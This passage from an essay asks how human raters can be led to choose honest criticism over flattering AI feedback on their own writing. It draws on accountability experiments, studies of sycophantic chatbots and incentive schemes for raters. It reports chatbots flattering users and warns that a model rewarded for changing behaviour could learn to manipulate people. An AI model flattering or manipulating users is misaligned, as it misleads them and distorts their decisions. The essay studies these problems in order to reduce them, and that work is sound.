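| 4 | 115 | 1 to 11 | 7.09 | 7.79 |

In the second experiment, accountable students gave themselves slightly less than a B on average, while the others gave themselves between a B+ and an A−. The effect did not depend on whether students expected the reviewer to be a prize-winning graduate student in English composition or a high school senior. Its size is uncertain because the difference was about 0.45 standard deviations in the first experiment and more than 2 in the second, although the procedures were very similar.

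The last two experiments tested possible causes. In the third, some students had to justify their grades in writing but stayed anonymous. They averaged 7.94, which was not reliably different from the 8.27 of students who had nothing to justify. In the fourth, accountable students who expected a harsh, judgmental reviewer averaged 6.37, while those who expected a relaxed one averaged 7.78, about the same as students who weren't accountable. A follow-up, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, found that expecting an evaluation reduces self-enhancement by making people think about their weaknesses.

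Most people who rate chatbot replies are anonymous, so giving them a box to explain their choice may do little. Raters would probably need to give their names and expect a real conversation with someone who will judge their reasons. That is possible in a paid project but not for thumbs-up buttons. It would also be uncomfortable, since students who were held accountable in the fourth experiment felt more nervous and tense than the others. Sedikides later described such methods as difficult to implement, with mixed and probably short-lived success.

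Accountability can also make judgment worse. Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, found that accountability can weaken a bias, have no effect or strengthen it, depending on how it is arranged. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms don't improve judgment. In the kind that does, people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

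This suggests telling the writer about the conversation before she reads either reply. If she hears about it after choosing, she may spend her effort defending her choice. The condition about past commitments is harder to meet, because she has already written the story and may feel she is defending it.

The reviewer's opinions should stay hidden because people tend to adopt the views of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability can lead managers to stress what their colleagues will accept over what is most accurate. If the writer learns that the developer is worried about flattery, she can please the developer by picking the critical reply every time, even when the story is good.

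### Lower grades and better grades

The lower grades students gave their own essays don't show that accountability made them more accurate. Nobody else graded the essays, so the accountable students may have been too hard on themselves. They may also have kept a high opinion of their essays and only acted modest. Sedikides and colleagues say their measure can't rule this out.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers use the example of intelligence analysts who have to decide which countries are building nuclear weapons. Unless accountability makes the analysts better at telling the countries apart, it can only trade missed weapons programs for false alarms. Similarly, an accountable writer might just reject more praise, deserved or not, as a harsh stranger would. To find out whether her judgment had improved, researchers would need teachers or editors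 to grade the work and see whether accountable writers agreed with them more closely.

Some experiments have found that accountability does not always make judgments more accurate. In *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, participants had to justify some of their judgments, chosen at random. This lowered their confidence but did not make them more accurate. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment* (2011) compared people who answered for how they reached a judgment with people who answered for its result. Answering for how they reached it led to better judgments when the clues could be added up, but not when they had to be considered in combination. Judging a short story seems closer to the second kind of task, because whether an ending works depends on what came before it.

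### Ratings compared with decisions

Developers could look at what people do after reading a reply, rather than paying raters or questioning them. Two experiments from 2026 compared people's ratings of AI advice with decisions that had real consequences.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30. Twenty-four of the 30 involved real money. Participants decided, for example, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to invest, or what tax someone owed. They first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

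The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the version with extra instructions. Most of the 249 experts surveyed expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot instead reduced the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, while the more sycophantic version left it almost unchanged. The ordinary chatbot also made people somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. It seems to have raised enough points people hadn't considered to outweigh its bias.

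Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They also said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later task, knowing that their answer might take effect. About 65% wanted the same one, and the share was 1.5 percentage points lower for the more sycophantic version, a difference that could be due to chance.

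People rated the chatbot about as useful when it was more sycophantic, even though the added sycophancy removed most of its effect on their decisions. A reward model trained on such ratings would have very little to learn from. People's certainty was a worse guide than their ratings, because the more sycophantic version made them more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did, although it seems to have reduced their errors by less.

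Real stakes may have helped participants notice which chatbot was useful, but the researchers did not vary the stakes independently, so the experiment doesn't show this. The ordinary chatbot may also have supplied as much validation as people wanted, as Naveed and Fain's results suggested for another default model. And a tax calculation has little to do with anyone's self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could have stronger effects where people's egos are involved.

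Ratings and decisions differed more clearly in an experiment that Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some discussed it with another participant, and some didn't discuss it with anyone.

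| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |
| Adviser affirmed the person's plan | 87% | 47% | – |
| Words written by the adviser | 525 | 65 | – |
| Average suggestion, when the adviser named an amount | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |

People rated the AI's advice 0.89 standard deviations higher for quality and the AI itself 0.92 higher for trustworthiness. They also noticed that it was more sycophantic. Yet donations did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and the AI could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

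Maier and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of adviser had similar effects because they recommended almost the same amounts. The AI may still have deserved its higher ratings, because it gave more facts and reasons. But the ratings show that people can strongly prefer one adviser even when both lead them to similar decisions. A developer who used the ratings to judge how much the advice changed people's choices would have been badly misled.

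Replacing people's ratings with their decisions is risky, because decisions show whether advice was persuasive, not whether it was right. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were less likely to apologize after reading a sycophantic reply, so flattery influences behavior too. A model rewarded for changing what people do could learn to manipulate them.

Having to act on the reply she picks improves the writer's choice only if she gains from choosing well. Suppose she can use only that reply to revise her story, which she then enters in a competition with a $500 prize. If she thinks the criticism would raise her chance of winning from 4% to 5%, picking it is worth $5 to her. The prize works like the bonus and has the same weakness, since it gives her no reason to pick the criticism if she thinks the story is already perfect.

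### Paying for accuracy without a known answer

Feedback on a short story has no answer key, so developers would need some other way to decide who earns the bonus.

People collecting preference data could mix in test pairs for which they already know the better reply, and pay raters according to their accuracy on those pairs. A third-party rater who can't tell which pairs are tests has a reason to judge all of them carefully. But a writer rating replies about her own story can easily tell which story is hers, so she could judge replies about other people's stories carefully and still favor flattering replies about her own.

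Random checks would solve that problem. After the writers had rated the replies, editors would judge one in every 20 of their stories. A $20 bonus on each checked story would give writers the same average incentive as $1 on every story, and editors would have much less to read. But if the editors are as lenient toward a nervous beginner as everyone else, the bonus will reward that leniency. And if the developer used the majority opinion of ordinary raters as the answer key, a writer who recognized flattery that they had missed would lose money.

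Later outcomes could also decide the bonus, but many would reward raters for always making the same choice. In the earlier example, a magazine rejected 95% of good stories and 99% of weak ones. If a rejection counted as proof that the criticism was accurate, picking the criticism would win the bonus at least 95% of the time, regardless of the story's quality. Tetlock and Mellers similarly note that a forecaster can do well in a Phoenix summer by always predicting no rain.

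They also warn that people manipulate the results that determine their pay. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses required earnings to grow every year, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. A writer could similarly manipulate her results by sending her story to a magazine that a friend edits. The test in which five readers try to tell the brothers apart is harder to manipulate, provided the developer chooses the readers. The writer's friends would be poor judges because they probably share her wish for the story to be good.

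Peer-prediction schemes pay each rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers, so they need neither an answer key nor an outcome. The simplest scheme pays her for agreeing with another rater about the same pair. But if 60% of raters choose the praise, a $1 bonus for agreement earns her 20 cents more, on average, for choosing it too. The payment therefore strengthens whatever bias the majority has.

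A better scheme subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. It pays the rater $1 if she agrees with someone about the same pair, and takes away $1 if her answer about that pair matches another person's answer about an unrelated pair. A rater who always chooses praise earns nothing on average, because her answers match other people's as often on unrelated pairs as on shared ones.

Suppose half the stories are good, and other raters choose praise for 90% of the good ones and 50% of the weak ones. A rater who is always right agrees with them on 70% of shared pairs and matches them on 50% of unrelated pairs, so she earns 20 cents per pair. A rater with the same habits as the others agrees on 66% and matches on 58%, so she earns 8 cents. The accurate rater earns more in this example, even though the others lean toward praise.

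Judging only by quality stops earning money when the other raters make the same mistakes for the same reason. Suppose half the writers say they are proud of their stories, their pride has nothing to do with quality, and the other raters choose praise for exactly those writers. A rater who judged only the stories' quality would agree with the others half the time on both shared and unrelated pairs and earn nothing, while a rater who copied their habit would earn 50 cents per pair.

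Other versions also ask raters to predict what everyone else will choose, then reward answers that are more common than the group predicted. This can help a minority who recognize a popular misconception, because they expect to be outvoted while everyone else expects agreement, but it can't help if nobody notices the mistake.

When a writer rates feedback on her own story, the other raters are strangers who didn't write it. Paying her to agree with them would give her a reason to set her pride aside and predict their ratings. But the developer would already have those ratings and could train on them without paying her.
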